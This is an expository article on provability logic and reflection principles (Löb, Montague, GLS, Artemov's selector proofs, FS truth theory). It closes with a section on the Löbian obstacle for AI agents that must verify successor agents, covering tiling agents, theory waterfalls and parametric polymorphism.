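The result also shows why S4 is not the logic of PA's provability. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is an axiom of S4, necessitation makes □(□⊥ → ⊥) a theorem. If the box means provability in PA, the axiom is the true statement Con(PA), but the theorem is the false statement that PA proves Con(PA). So S4 proves something false about PA, not just something PA cannot prove. Logicians later gave S4 an arithmetical meaning by replacing the box, which means only that some proof exists, with symbols for particular proofs.

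### Operators or predicates?

Montague concluded that necessity should be an operator, because if one treats it as a predicate of sentences, "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, must be sacrificed". Hilary Putnam agreed in 1967 that there is no paradox as long as the box is a connective. The philosopher W. V. Quine had urged treating it as a predicate. The operator view became standard.

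Using an operator instead of a predicate limits what can be expressed, as Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch point out in *Possible-Worlds Semantics for Modal Notions Conceived as Predicates*. An operator must attach to a particular formula, so it does not combine with words such as "every" and "some". Halbach and Welch's *Necessities and necessary truths* gives the example "All laws of physics are necessary", which is easy to formalise with a predicate but has no straightforward formalisation with an operator in first-order logic. Provability has the same problem. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses consistency with a box alone, but another natural way to express it, "no sentence is both provable and refutable", requires a predicate and a quantifier over sentences. (A consistent theory cannot prove this version of its own consistency either, by a theorem of Robert Jeroslow that Saitou and Noguchi also checked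 in Lean.) Halbach defends the predicate view in *Modal Predicates* (2020), partly because operators are so limited.

Those who prefer predicates have to weaken Montague's assumptions, for example by restricting the sentences to which the principles apply. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1986 that the principles are consistent for "regular" sentences, which are those we obtain by translating formulas with an operator into the language with a predicate. Montague's D has no counterpart among the operator formulas, so it is not regular and line 2 of the proof is unavailable. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus later extended the result to a larger class of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a general difficulty with this approach, that it is not clear how to separate "normal" sentences from pathological ones. Des Rivières and Levesque define their class precisely,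 but their predicate is consistent because it can do no more than an operator can.

Another possibility is to restrict necessitation. John Myhill did this in 1960 by allowing the rule only for purely arithmetical sentences. D contains the predicate N, so this restriction blocks line 6. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) instead restricts the rule by where a sentence comes from, allowing it only for consequences of axioms marked as global, which include those of PA. With this restriction, a weakened form of S4 with a predicate is consistent with arithmetic. Reflection for D cannot be among the global axioms, because D would then be a consequence of them and line 6 would follow.

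*Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic* argues that no such sacrifice is necessary. It claims that Montague's theorem counts against modal predicates only given a further assumption, which one need not accept. It constructs possible-worlds models for languages with several modal predicates. For a wide class of operator logics, these models make true exactly the same principles as the operator logic, once operators are translated into predicates.

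Grim instead built an operator that is subject to the paradox of the knower. His system extends a weak theory of arithmetic with quantifiers over propositions. It assigns to each formula A another formula without free variables, the counter-formula of A, which serves as the code for A in place of the usual number. The system can also represent the operation that the diagonal lemma requires. An operator attached to the counter-formula of A, with the intended meaning "A is known", leads to a contradiction under principles like those listed above, whereas an operator attached to A itself does not under the corresponding principles.

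One could object that Grim's operator is really a predicate, since it applies to codes. Grim grants that the objection has some force, but replies that the distinction between operators and predicates is then not the usual one between expressions that attach to sentences and expressions that attach to names. In his view, what matters is how much a system can express, not the grammar of its modal expressions.

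The logic of provability supports Grim. PA's provability predicate applies to codes and is subject to the diagonal lemma, yet it obeys a well-behaved modal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that provability logic meets all the requirements Quine set in 1953 for treating modality syntactically. Provability logic does this without reflection. Lacking reflection is reasonable for provability in PA but would be a serious loss for knowledge or necessity. Montague's theorem therefore shows that a predicate cannot have both reflection and necessitation for every sentence of a language in which it has a fixed point such as D, but not that modal predicates are impossible.

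### GLS: what is true about provability

Montague's contradiction requires a sentence like D, reflection and necessitation. Three logics avoid it by leaving out one of these each.

| Logic | Proves D ↔ ¬□D for some D | Reflection | Necessitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| GL | Yes | No | Yes |
| GLS | Yes | Yes | No |

The axioms of GLS are all the theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A. Its only rule is modus ponens. (Saitou and Noguchi call it S, after Solovay.) Necessitation still applies inside GL, so □A is a theorem of GLS whenever A is a theorem of GL, but we may not apply the rule to anything that depends on reflection. Restoring it would make GLS inconsistent in three lines:

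1. □⊥ → ⊥, by reflection.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), by necessitation.
3. □⊥, by Löb's axiom, and hence ⊥, by line 1.

Solovay's second theorem, from the same 1976 paper as the first, explains what GLS is for:

GLS ⊢ A if and only if A* is true for every reading *.

GL, by contrast, proves A exactly when PA *proves* A* for every reading. The two logics distinguish truth from provability, which the assumption φ ↔ □φ makes equivalent.

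| Formula | Meaning for PA | In GL? | In GLS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| □p → □□p | If PA proves a sentence, PA proves that it does | Yes | Yes |
| □p → p | What PA proves is true | No | Yes |
| ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent | No | Yes |
| ¬□¬□⊥ | PA does not prove its own consistency | No | Yes |
| p → □p | PA proves every truth | No | No |

Necessitation fails in GLS because its theorems are truths about PA, some of which PA does not prove. For example, GLS proves ¬□⊥ but refutes □¬□⊥, the formula that necessitation would derive from it.

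One direction of Solovay's second theorem is easy. Every reading of a theorem of GL is a theorem of PA, and therefore true. Every reading of □A → A is true because PA is sound. Modus ponens preserves truth, so every reading of a formula derived from these is also true.

For the other direction, suppose that GLS does not prove A. We need a reading under which A is false. Consider the instance □B → B for each boxed formula □B that occurs in A. GL does not prove that these instances together imply A, since GLS would then prove A. So some finite tree has a root where all these instances are true and A is false. We reuse the function h from the proof of Solovay's first theorem, which starts at an extra world 0 below the root and never leaves it. Let the same letters be true at world 0 as at the root.

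Every formula that occurs in A then has the same truth value at world 0 as at the root. The important case is a formula □B that is true at the root. B is then true at every world above the root, and also at the root itself, because □B → B holds there. By the same reasoning applied to the shorter formula B, it is also true at world 0. PA can therefore prove the reading of B by considering each world where h might end up, so the reading of □B is true. If □B is false at the root, B is false at some world j above it. Since h stays at world 0, PA does not prove that h ends up somewhere other than j, so it does not prove the reading of B. Because h ends up at world 0, the reading of A is false, just as A is false at the root.

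The argument also gives a decision procedure for whether A is always true. We check whether GL proves that the instances of reflection for the boxed formulas in A imply A.

The usual Kripke models do not suit GLS because whenever a formula is true at all worlds of such a model, the same formula with a box in front is too. Logicians instead extend a finite model downwards with an infinite chain of worlds. A formula is a theorem of GLS if, in every model of this kind, it is true at all worlds beyond some point in the chain. The tables for solving equations world by world followed the same principle.

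GLS applies only to sound theories, because an unsound theory proves some false sentence, for which reflection is false. Lev Beklemishev classified the logics that describe what is true about provability in other theories, and Saitou and Noguchi verified the classification in Lean. For a theory that is Σ1-sound but not sound, the correct logic is weaker than GLS, adding to GL only ¬□⊥ and the formulas □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B) instead of full reflection. Yet both this theory and PA have GL as the logic of what they *prove* about their own provability, even though only PA is sound.

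### True and provable

A single modality can also combine truth and provability. Let ⊡A abbreviate A ∧ □A, meaning that A is both true and provable. This modality satisfies reflection, since A ∧ □A implies A. It also satisfies necessitation, because if PA proves A, it also proves □A and hence A ∧ □A. The resulting logic, Grz, is named after Andrzej Grzegorczyk and extends S4. GL and GLS have the same theorems among formulas whose only boxes are ⊡, as Saitou and Noguchi also verified. So PA can prove every law of this modality that is always true.

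Montague's theorem does not apply to ⊡, because φ ∧ □φ uses the sentence φ itself as well as its code. To turn ⊡ into a predicate, we would need a formula N(x) for which PA proves N(⌜φ⌝) ↔ (φ ∧ □φ) for every φ. N would then satisfy both of Montague's principles, which would make PA inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, no such formula exists.

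## Can a formal system be built that trusts its own proofs?

A theory fully trusts its own proofs if it proves the reflection schema, □φ → φ for every sentence φ, where the box means provability in that theory. By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory does this if its box meets the derivability conditions. Montague's theorem likewise rules out any predicate that combines reflection with necessitation for all sentences. Logicians have tried to avoid both results by dropping different assumptions.

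### Adding trust from outside

The oldest approach gives up the requirement that the box refer to the theory's own proofs. Start with PA, add the axiom that PA is consistent, then add the axiom that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on:

PA₀ = PA, and PAₙ₊₁ = PAₙ + Con(PAₙ).

Each theory PAₙ proves that the previous one is consistent but does not prove its own consistency, so each is strictly stronger than the one before, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes. Alan Turing introduced such progressions in his doctoral thesis and continued them beyond the finite stages. Stage ω, called PA_ω, is the union of all the theories PAₙ, and stage ω + 1 adds Con(PA_ω).

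From stage ω on, much depends on how one describes the axioms. Two programs may list the same infinite set of axioms even though PA cannot prove that they do. Turing used this to show that progressions can reach every true Π1 sentence. A Π1 sentence has the form "every number has property P", where a finite calculation settles whether any given number has P.

1. Suppose that every number does have P. Write a program that lists the axioms of PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on, and checks 0, 1, 2, … for P as it goes. Let U be the theory whose axioms the program lists.
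2. Instruct the program to add Con(U) to its list if it ever finds a number without P.
3. There is no such number, so U has exactly the axioms of PA_ω, and U + Con(U) is a version of stage ω + 1.
4. PA proves that if some number lacked P, then U would have its own consistency as an axiom and would therefore be inconsistent. So U + Con(U) proves that every number has P.

We can't use this to discover new truths. If some number lacked P, U would be inconsistent, so we have no reason to trust U + Con(U) unless we already know that every number has P.

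Turing also considered adding local reflection, □φ → φ for each sentence φ, and conjectured that this would prove a larger class of truths. Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962. If a theory proves φ, it already proves □φ → φ. If it does not prove φ, then ¬□φ is a true Π1 sentence that implies □φ → φ. Iterated local reflection therefore never proves more than PA plus all true Π1 sentences.

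Feferman then used uniform reflection, ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), which covers every number x in a single sentence. He showed that iterating this principle can yield a proof of every true sentence of arithmetic. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), his proof, like Turing's, uses non-standard definitions of the axioms. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that Feferman stressed that the result has little bearing on what we can come to know.

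### Changing the provability predicate

Another approach still refers to the theory's own proofs but expresses provability differently, so that one of the derivability conditions fails. Rosser's predicate, for example, excludes any proof of a sentence whose negation has a shorter proof. PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense. It has a proof of 0 ≠ 1, and it can prove that none of the finitely many shorter candidates is a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore be longer and would not count.

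The argument ignores all longer proofs, so it shows little about consistency. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck, in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, points out that the weak theory Q proves the Rosser consistency of many *inconsistent* theories. It does so whenever a theory's first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first proof of 0 = 1.

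Feferman's 1960 predicate instead changes the definition of an axiom. With the axioms of PA numbered, the nth counts as an axiom only if the first n are consistent together. All of them qualify, because PA is consistent. PA can now prove that no contradiction follows from the axioms that qualify. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, and the last of these would be the nth for some n. It would qualify only if the first n were consistent, so they could not yield a contradiction.

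Feferman's predicate meets D1 because PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, and so can prove that any particular axiom qualifies. It also meets D2, so it must fail D3, since otherwise the second incompleteness theorem would apply. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) cites Feferman's paper when discussing unusual provability predicates and consistency statements for which that theorem may fail.

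Kreisel's two answers to Henkin's question relied on the same freedom, but he later considered his approach a mistake. According to *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026), he proposed that a predicate should count as a sensible provability predicate only if the theory could verify conditions like Löb's for it. Neither Rosser's predicate nor Feferman's qualifies under this rule.

### How little brings the theorem back

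Because PA proves Rosser consistency, every Rosser predicate fails D2 or D3. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) reports that Toshiyasu Arai built one Rosser predicate that satisfies D2 and another that satisfies D3. So neither condition can simply be dropped from the second incompleteness theorem, but weaker conditions are enough.

Taishi Kurahashi, in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, replaces D2 with two of its consequences:

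- E: if PA ⊢ φ ↔ ψ, then PA ⊢ □φ ↔ □ψ.
- C: PA ⊢ (□φ ∧ □ψ) → □(φ ∧ ψ).

Together with D1 and D3, these are enough. The proof uses Gödel's sentence G, for which PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

1. By E, □G → □¬□G.
2. By D3, □G → □□G.
3. By C, □G therefore implies □(□G ∧ ¬□G), which by E is equivalent to □⊥.
4. If PA proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and hence G. By D1 it would then prove □G as well, and would be inconsistent.

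D3 can also be weakened. Kurahashi shows that it is enough for PA to prove, for some fixed n and k of at least 1, that any sentence with n boxes in front implies the same sentence with n + k boxes in front.

Without C, the result depends on how one states consistency. Steps 1 and 2 still prevent PA from proving every instance of □φ → ¬□¬φ, the statement that φ and ¬φ are not both provable. But PA may prove ¬□⊥. The 2022 paper cites a Rosser predicate that satisfies D3 and a condition stronger than E. C must fail for this predicate, so PA cannot always combine proofs of φ and ¬φ into a proof of a contradiction. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) constructs three more Rosser predicates to show which sets of conditions are too weak for which versions of the theorem.

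A provability predicate can therefore avoid the second incompleteness theorem only if it lacks some ordinary feature of proofs. If a theory proves its own consistency as stated with such a predicate, we have no more reason to rely on its proofs than we had before.

### Naming the proof

Instead of stating only that φ has a proof, we can specify the proof. Write t:φ for "t is the code of a proof of φ". For each particular number t and each sentence φ, PA proves

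t:φ → φ.

If t codes a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the implication follows. If it does not, PA can verify this by calculation, and the implication holds because its antecedent is false. Sergei Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) attributes the suggestion to a 1938 lecture by Gödel. Artemov and Tyko Strassen proved it independently in 1992.

Explicit reflection avoids Montague's contradiction. Fix a number t, and let D be a sentence for which PA ⊢ D ↔ ¬(t:D). Informally, D means that t is not a proof of D. Reflection gives ¬(t:D), and therefore D, as in Montague's argument. Since PA has now proved D, that proof has some code u, and PA proves u:D. A contradiction would require t:D, but u and t are different numbers.

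In the 1990s Artemov developed this idea into the logic of proofs, which replaces the boxes of S4 with terms for particular proofs.

| Axiom of S4 | Axiom of the logic of proofs |
|---|---|
| □A → A | t:A → A |
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | s:(A → B) → (t:A → (s·t):B) |
| □A → □□A | t:A → !t:(t:A) |

Here s·t is the proof obtained from s and t by modus ponens, !t is a proof that t is correct, and s + t is a proof of everything that s or t proves. Artemov showed that replacing the boxes in any theorem of S4 with suitable terms gives a theorem of this logic.

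This gives Gödel's 1933 reading of S4 an exact meaning. The S4 theorem □¬□⊥, which is false when □ means provability in PA, becomes s:¬(x:⊥), or "s is a proof that x is not a proof of a contradiction", and such an s exists for every number x.

Explicit reflection is of limited use, however. Anyone who has the proof t can check it and repeat its steps to obtain φ, so the principle yields no new theorems. Relying on an unseen proof requires □φ → φ, which covers every possible t at once and is still subject to Löb's theorem.

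### Artemov's case that PA proves its own consistency

Artemov has also used explicit proofs to argue that PA can prove its own consistency. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov writes that David Hilbert, whose programme called for consistency proofs, treated consistency as a series of claims, one for each derivation. Let C(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". The series is C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, whereas Con(PA) is the single sentence ∀x C(x).

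PA proves each C(n) by calculation. Artemov does not count this as a proof of the series, since PA must also be able to verify that every claim has a proof. He therefore asks for a *selector*, a computable function s for which

PA ⊢ ∀x [s(x):C(x)].

Given a derivation, his selector builds a proof that it does not end in a contradiction.

1. Find a level of complexity that covers every formula in the derivation.
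2. Take the formula of arithmetic that defines truth up to that level.
3. Prove that the axioms in the derivation are true in this sense and that the rules preserve truth, so every line is true.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it is not in the derivation.

PA can verify that this always works, but it cannot merge the results into one proof of ∀x C(x), because more complex derivations need stronger axioms. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) concludes that the second incompleteness theorem rules out only "compact" consistency proofs, in which the selected proofs all use some fixed finite set of PA's axioms.

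The theory PA_ω gives a simpler example, which Artemov credits to a question from Moshe Vardi. Every derivation in PA_ω belongs to some PAₙ, and Con(PAₙ) is an axiom of PA_ω. PA_ω can therefore prove that any given derivation does not end in a contradiction, although it does not prove Con(PA_ω). Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) extends Artemov's method to set theory and many other theories.

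Logicians accept these theorems but disagree about whether they amount to a proof of consistency. Artemov argues that ∀x C(x) is too strong, because in some models of PA the variable x also ranges over infinite "numbers" that do not code any real derivation. But this is true of every general statement in PA, including Goldbach's conjecture, so it gives no special reason to treat consistency as a series. PA also lacks the form of reflection it would need to get from "for every x, PA proves C(x)" to "for every x, C(x)".

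Heck's message raised another problem. For any theory T that includes Q, a modest fragment of PA proves that, for every x, T proves "x is not a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If T is consistent, each of these claims is true and T can verify it by calculation. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything. The result therefore holds even when T is PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood him, since he had discussed this notion only to reject it.

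Artemov (2026) acknowledges that requiring an explicit selector does not remove the difficulty. A selector can be defined that checks whether x is a proof of 0 = 1. If it is not, the selector returns the calculation that confirms this, and if it is, the selector derives C(x) from the contradiction. PA proves that this selector works too. Artemov excludes it because it does not come from a genuine argument for consistency. He admits that this is an informal judgement, but says that logicians make a similar one when they dismiss Rosser's predicate. In *Forward: Provability of Consistency* (2019), Chow had already compared Artemov's argument to an earlier one by Michael Detlefsen that relied on Rosser predicates, and said he found Detlefsen's argument unconvincing.

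Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, takes no side but gives a result that helps to settle how much a selector proof is worth. A theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when

T ⊢ Con(T) → Con(W).

If W is T itself, the condition is trivial, so a selector proof in PA of PA's consistency is no evidence that PA is consistent. The condition is informative for other theories W. It implies that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), though PA does have selector proofs of the consistency of some other extensions of PA.

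Artemov concludes that there is no logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. His result lets a system certify any derivation it is given, but does not let it infer φ merely from the fact that a proof of φ exists.

### Weakening arithmetic

Dan Willard studied theories with an axiom that amounts to "I am consistent". By the diagonal lemma, a sentence can state that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from a given set of axioms together with that sentence itself. Adding such a sentence to PA produces an inconsistent theory, by the second incompleteness theorem. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) describes how weak a theory must be to remain consistent when such an axiom is added.

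Willard's theories can express "x times y is z", but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. This matters because the usual proofs of the derivability conditions build longer proofs out of shorter ones. A theory that does not prove that large enough numbers exist may be unable to prove that those longer proofs exist.

The kind of proof matters as well. A semantic tableau proves a sentence by breaking its negation into simpler parts along branching paths until every path contains a contradiction. Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary proofs, but they can be far longer because they do not use modus ponens. A weak theory may therefore be unable to prove D2 for tableaux, the condition that if φ and φ → ψ have tableau proofs, then so does ψ.

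The boundary between success and failure is quite sharp:

- Some theories that prove that every two numbers have a sum can prove their own consistency for tableau proofs. Most theories that also prove that products exist cannot.
- For ordinary proofs with modus ponens, no natural theory can prove its own consistency if it proves even that every number has a successor. Some theories that do not prove this can.

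The 2020 paper adds that the tableau systems fail if every sentence of the form φ ∨ ¬φ becomes an axiom. Tableaux already prove all these sentences, but using them as axioms shortens proofs, and the axiom "I am consistent" must then cover the shorter proofs too. The second incompleteness theorem then applies again.

For every consistent extension of PA, Willard constructs a self-verifying theory that proves counterparts of all the extension's Π1 theorems. If the extension is PA + Con(PA), these include a counterpart of the statement that PA is consistent. However, such a theory cannot prove some of the most elementary facts of arithmetic, such as that any two numbers have a product.

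### Weakening the rules for truth

One can start with a truth predicate instead of a provability predicate and weaken its rules until Montague's argument no longer works. Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard did this in 1987 with the theory now called FS, which adds a truth predicate T to PA. Under its axioms, truth follows the usual rules for connectives and quantifiers. For example, ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not, and ∀x φ(x) is true exactly when φ(n) is true for every number n.

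FS has no axiom T(φ) → φ or φ → T(φ) for all sentences. *Does FS Violate the Deduction Theorem?* describes the two rules it has instead:

- If FS ⊢ φ, then FS ⊢ T(φ).
- If FS ⊢ T(φ), then FS ⊢ φ.

Both are rules of proof, so FS does not provide T(D) → D, which Montague's argument needs. Löb's theorem does not apply either, because the counterpart of D3, T(φ) → T(T(φ)), fails for some φ. It must fail because FS proves that ⊥ is not true and its truth predicate meets the counterparts of D1 and D2.

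FS is consistent, but Vann McGee proved in 1985 that any theory of truth with these features is ω-inconsistent. This means that, for some property, the theory proves that some number has the property, but also proves that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every natural number. No contradiction follows, because a proof can use only finitely many of these results. But the theory's claims cannot all be true of the ordinary natural numbers.

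McGee's argument uses a sentence about repeated applications of the truth predicate T. For any sentence A, let T¹A be T(A), T²A be T(T(A)), and so on. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence W that FS proves equivalent to "for some n ≥ 1, TⁿW does not hold".

1. Suppose that W is false. Then TⁿW holds for every n ≥ 1. In particular, T(W) holds.
2. T(TⁿW) also holds for every n ≥ 1, since this is just Tⁿ⁺¹W. Because truth respects "every", it is true that TⁿW holds for every n ≥ 1.
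3. That statement is equivalent to ¬W, so T(¬W) holds, and therefore T(W) does not. This contradicts step 1.
4. So FS proves W. By the first rule, it also proves T¹W, T²W, T³W and so on.

FS thus proves TⁿW for each particular n, but also proves that TⁿW fails for some n. Its purely arithmetical theorems are still true, so the problem affects only what it proves about truth.

### Allowing probabilities

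In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability and required only that a system describe its own probabilities approximately.

Let μ assign a probability to every sentence of a language that contains a symbol P, which is meant to stand for μ itself. The assignment is coherent if it gives theorems probability 1 and contradictions probability 0, and if μ(φ) is always the sum of μ(φ ∧ ψ) and μ(φ ∧ ¬ψ). The paper's reflection principle is that for all rational numbers a and b,

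if a < μ(φ) < b, then μ(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

So if μ assigns φ a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is in that range. The paper proves that a coherent assignment with this property exists.

To see how it avoids the liar paradox, take a sentence S that is equivalent to "P(S) < ½".

- If μ(S) were below ½, μ would be certain that P(S) < ½, which is equivalent to S. So μ(S) would be 1.
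- If μ(S) were above ½, μ would be certain that P(S) > ½, which implies ¬S. So μ(S) would be 0.

The only remaining value is exactly ½. The strict inequalities make μ assign probability 1 to the claim that P(S) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and likewise for any narrower interval around ½, but not to the claim that P(S) is exactly ½. If μ assigned probability 1 to that last claim, S would have probability 0. Instead, μ assigns probability ½ to the claim that P(S) is below ½ by less than any positive rational number.

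The infinitely small error is one drawback. Another is that the existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem from topology and gives no way to calculate μ. In fact, no program can compute μ even to within ⅓ if μ gives all theorems of PA probability 1. Such a program would separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes, which no algorithm can do.

The principle also concerns whether the system's beliefs about its own probabilities are accurate, which is not quite the same as whether the system trusts those probabilities. A probabilistic counterpart of □φ → φ would be that φ has probability at least ½, given that P(φ) is at least ½. This fails for S, because S is certainly false given that P(S) is at least ½.

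## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

An agent that rewrites its own program, or builds another agent to continue its work, must judge future decisions. In 2008, Yudkowsky remarked in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* that self-modifying AIs might be unable to trust a proof system identical to their own. He and Marcello Herreshoff developed the idea in a 2013 draft paper, which he announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a tile repeating across a floor. The most direct way to build such an agent fails because of Löb's theorem, and this failure became known as the Löbian obstacle.

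### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let T be a theory such as PA, and let safe(a) be a sentence meaning that action a does no harm. The agent performs an action a only after finding a proof of safe(a) in T. If it finds no such proof for any action, it does nothing, which we assume is safe.

Suppose the agent can build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Building the successor is also an action, so the agent first needs a proof that everything the successor does will be safe. Let does(a) mean that the successor performs a.

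1. By examining the successor's program, the agent can prove does(a) → □safe(a), where the box means provability in T.
2. It needs to prove does(a) → safe(a).
3. The missing link is □safe(a) → safe(a), which is reflection for the sentence safe(a).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves safe(a).

The agent cannot avoid step 3 if the successor performs every action it can prove safe. In that case, does(a) and □safe(a) are provably equivalent, so steps 2 and 3 require the same thing. To approve the successor, the agent would have to prove safe(a) for every action available to the successor, including harmful actions the successor would never perform.

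*A simple model of the Loebstacle* reports a similar failure of self-trust in a sequence of agents that all use the same formal system and search in a fixed order for proofs about their prospects.

The agent can still use any proof it is shown. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine learns only □A, and it cannot infer A from that. It has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. Sometimes this is impossible in practice, because a short argument can show that a proof exists even when the proof is far too long to check.

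So the agent can check particular proofs, but it cannot vouch in advance for all the proofs that its successor might find.

### Why the agent cannot simply look ahead

An agent cannot work out and check every action of a smarter successor in advance, because if it could predict them all, the successor would not be any smarter. It must therefore reason about the successor in general terms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself.

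Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the verification of two military systems. Existing methods of program verification might ensure that a drone obeys its rules of engagement. It would be much harder to verify an AI general that runs a whole war and devises strategies nobody anticipated.

In a 2015 report, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed work on this kind of reasoning, which they call Vingean reflection. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect the Vingean principle, because to compare two actions the agent must already have worked out what it would do after each. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but they studied proof-based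 agents because these seemed the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

### A chain of weaker theories

An agent can vouch for a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and form Tₖ₊₁ by adding to Tₖ every sentence □φ → φ, where □ means provability in Tₖ. An agent that uses Tₖ₊₁ can complete step 3 for a successor that uses Tₖ.

This is a progression of theories like Turing's, in reverse order. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of approved descendants, but each can prove less than its parent, and the last cannot approve a successor. Starting at an infinite stage does not help. If the first agent uses the union of all the theories Tₖ, its successor must use some particular Tₖ, and only finitely many generations can follow.

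The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that this also looks like a problem for people who build AI, if they can trust only systems that reason more weakly than they do.

### A chain that never ends

Surprisingly, an infinite descending chain is possible. Let ψ(n) mean that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. With the diagonal lemma we can define theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, where Sₙ is PA plus the following axiom for every φ:

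ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ), where □ₙ₊₁ means provability in Sₙ₊₁.

If ZFC is consistent, PA can verify each particular ψ(n) by calculation. Sₙ therefore proves reflection for Sₙ₊₁, and an agent that uses Sₙ can approve a successor that uses Sₙ₊₁, without end. These theories are all consistent if ZFC is:

1. Suppose that ZFC were inconsistent. Then ψ(n) would be false from some n onwards, so the added axioms of those theories would hold trivially and the theories would be sound. The theory just before them adds only reflection for a sound theory, so it would be sound too, and so on back to S₀.
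2. ZFC can carry out this argument. It therefore proves that if any Sₙ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
3. If some Sₙ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this by calculation and would prove its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent, contrary to our assumption.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of discussions at a MIRI workshop, calls the scheme Marcello's Waterfall, after Herreshoff. The scheme suffers from the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button at some time. Agent n uses Sₙ and leaves the button alone exactly when Sₙ proves that a later agent will press it. Sₙ can prove this by cases. Either agent n + 1 presses the button, or Sₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will. In the second case a later agent will press it, by reflection for Sₙ₊₁. So Sₙ proves that a later agent will press the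 button, and agent n leaves it alone. The same holds for every n, so nobody ever presses it. The theories are consistent but not sound, since each proves the false statement that a later agent will press the button.

The consistency waterfall avoids this because its theories add only the weaker axiom ψ(n) → Con(Sₙ₊₁). The same argument shows that these theories are consistent. They are also sound, because the added axioms assert only consistency.

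Consistency is enough for goals of the form "nothing unsafe ever happens", as long as a finite calculation can detect any unsafe event. If Sₙ₊₁ proved such a statement and it were false, Sₙ₊₁ could also prove by calculation that the unsafe event occurs, so it would be inconsistent. But consistency does not guarantee that a later agent will press the button, so an agent cannot use this argument to justify putting off pressing it.

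### One theory with an unspecified horizon

In both waterfalls the agent has to change its theory at every step. Parametric polymorphism, later renamed model polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. The version below works in arithmetic.

Add to PA's language a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. Let T be PA plus the following axiom for every sentence φ(κ), where the box means provability in T itself:

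κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

If T proves a statement about κ, its added axioms imply the same statement about κ − 1. Induction on κ shows that all theorems of T are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the added axioms hold trivially. If all the theorems are true when κ is n, then the added axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and therefore so are the theorems.

The agent now performs an action only if T proves that nothing unsafe will happen in the next κ steps. Its successor follows the same rule one step later. The agent can infer from the successor's proof that the κ − 1 steps after its own will be safe. It checks its own step directly, which makes κ steps in all. If κ is 0, there is nothing to check. The agent can therefore approve a successor with the same theory and rule. Since the theorems hold for every value of κ, no unsafe event occurs after any number of steps.

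The button causes no trouble either. If a successor has proved that someone will press the button, the agent can infer that someone will press it only if κ > 0, which T does not prove.

In late 2015 Kumar and Fallenstein planned to develop toy agents of this kind in HOL proof assistants, according to MIRI's *New paper*.

The workshop summary describes two tests that go beyond successors. In the imitation problem, an agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent knows that the copy performs only actions it has proved safe, so it should be able to save time by copying that action. Under parametric polymorphism it cannot, because the copy's proof covers κ steps from now but yields a guarantee for only κ − 1. The agent can trust copies about later decisions but not about the present one.

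A commenter objected that an agent should not always accept such evidence. If a reliable predictor told the agent that it was about to perform some action, the agent could conclude that the action was safe and perform it, whatever the action was. The summary now specifies that the copy must have decided without imitating another copy, or that any chain of imitation must end.

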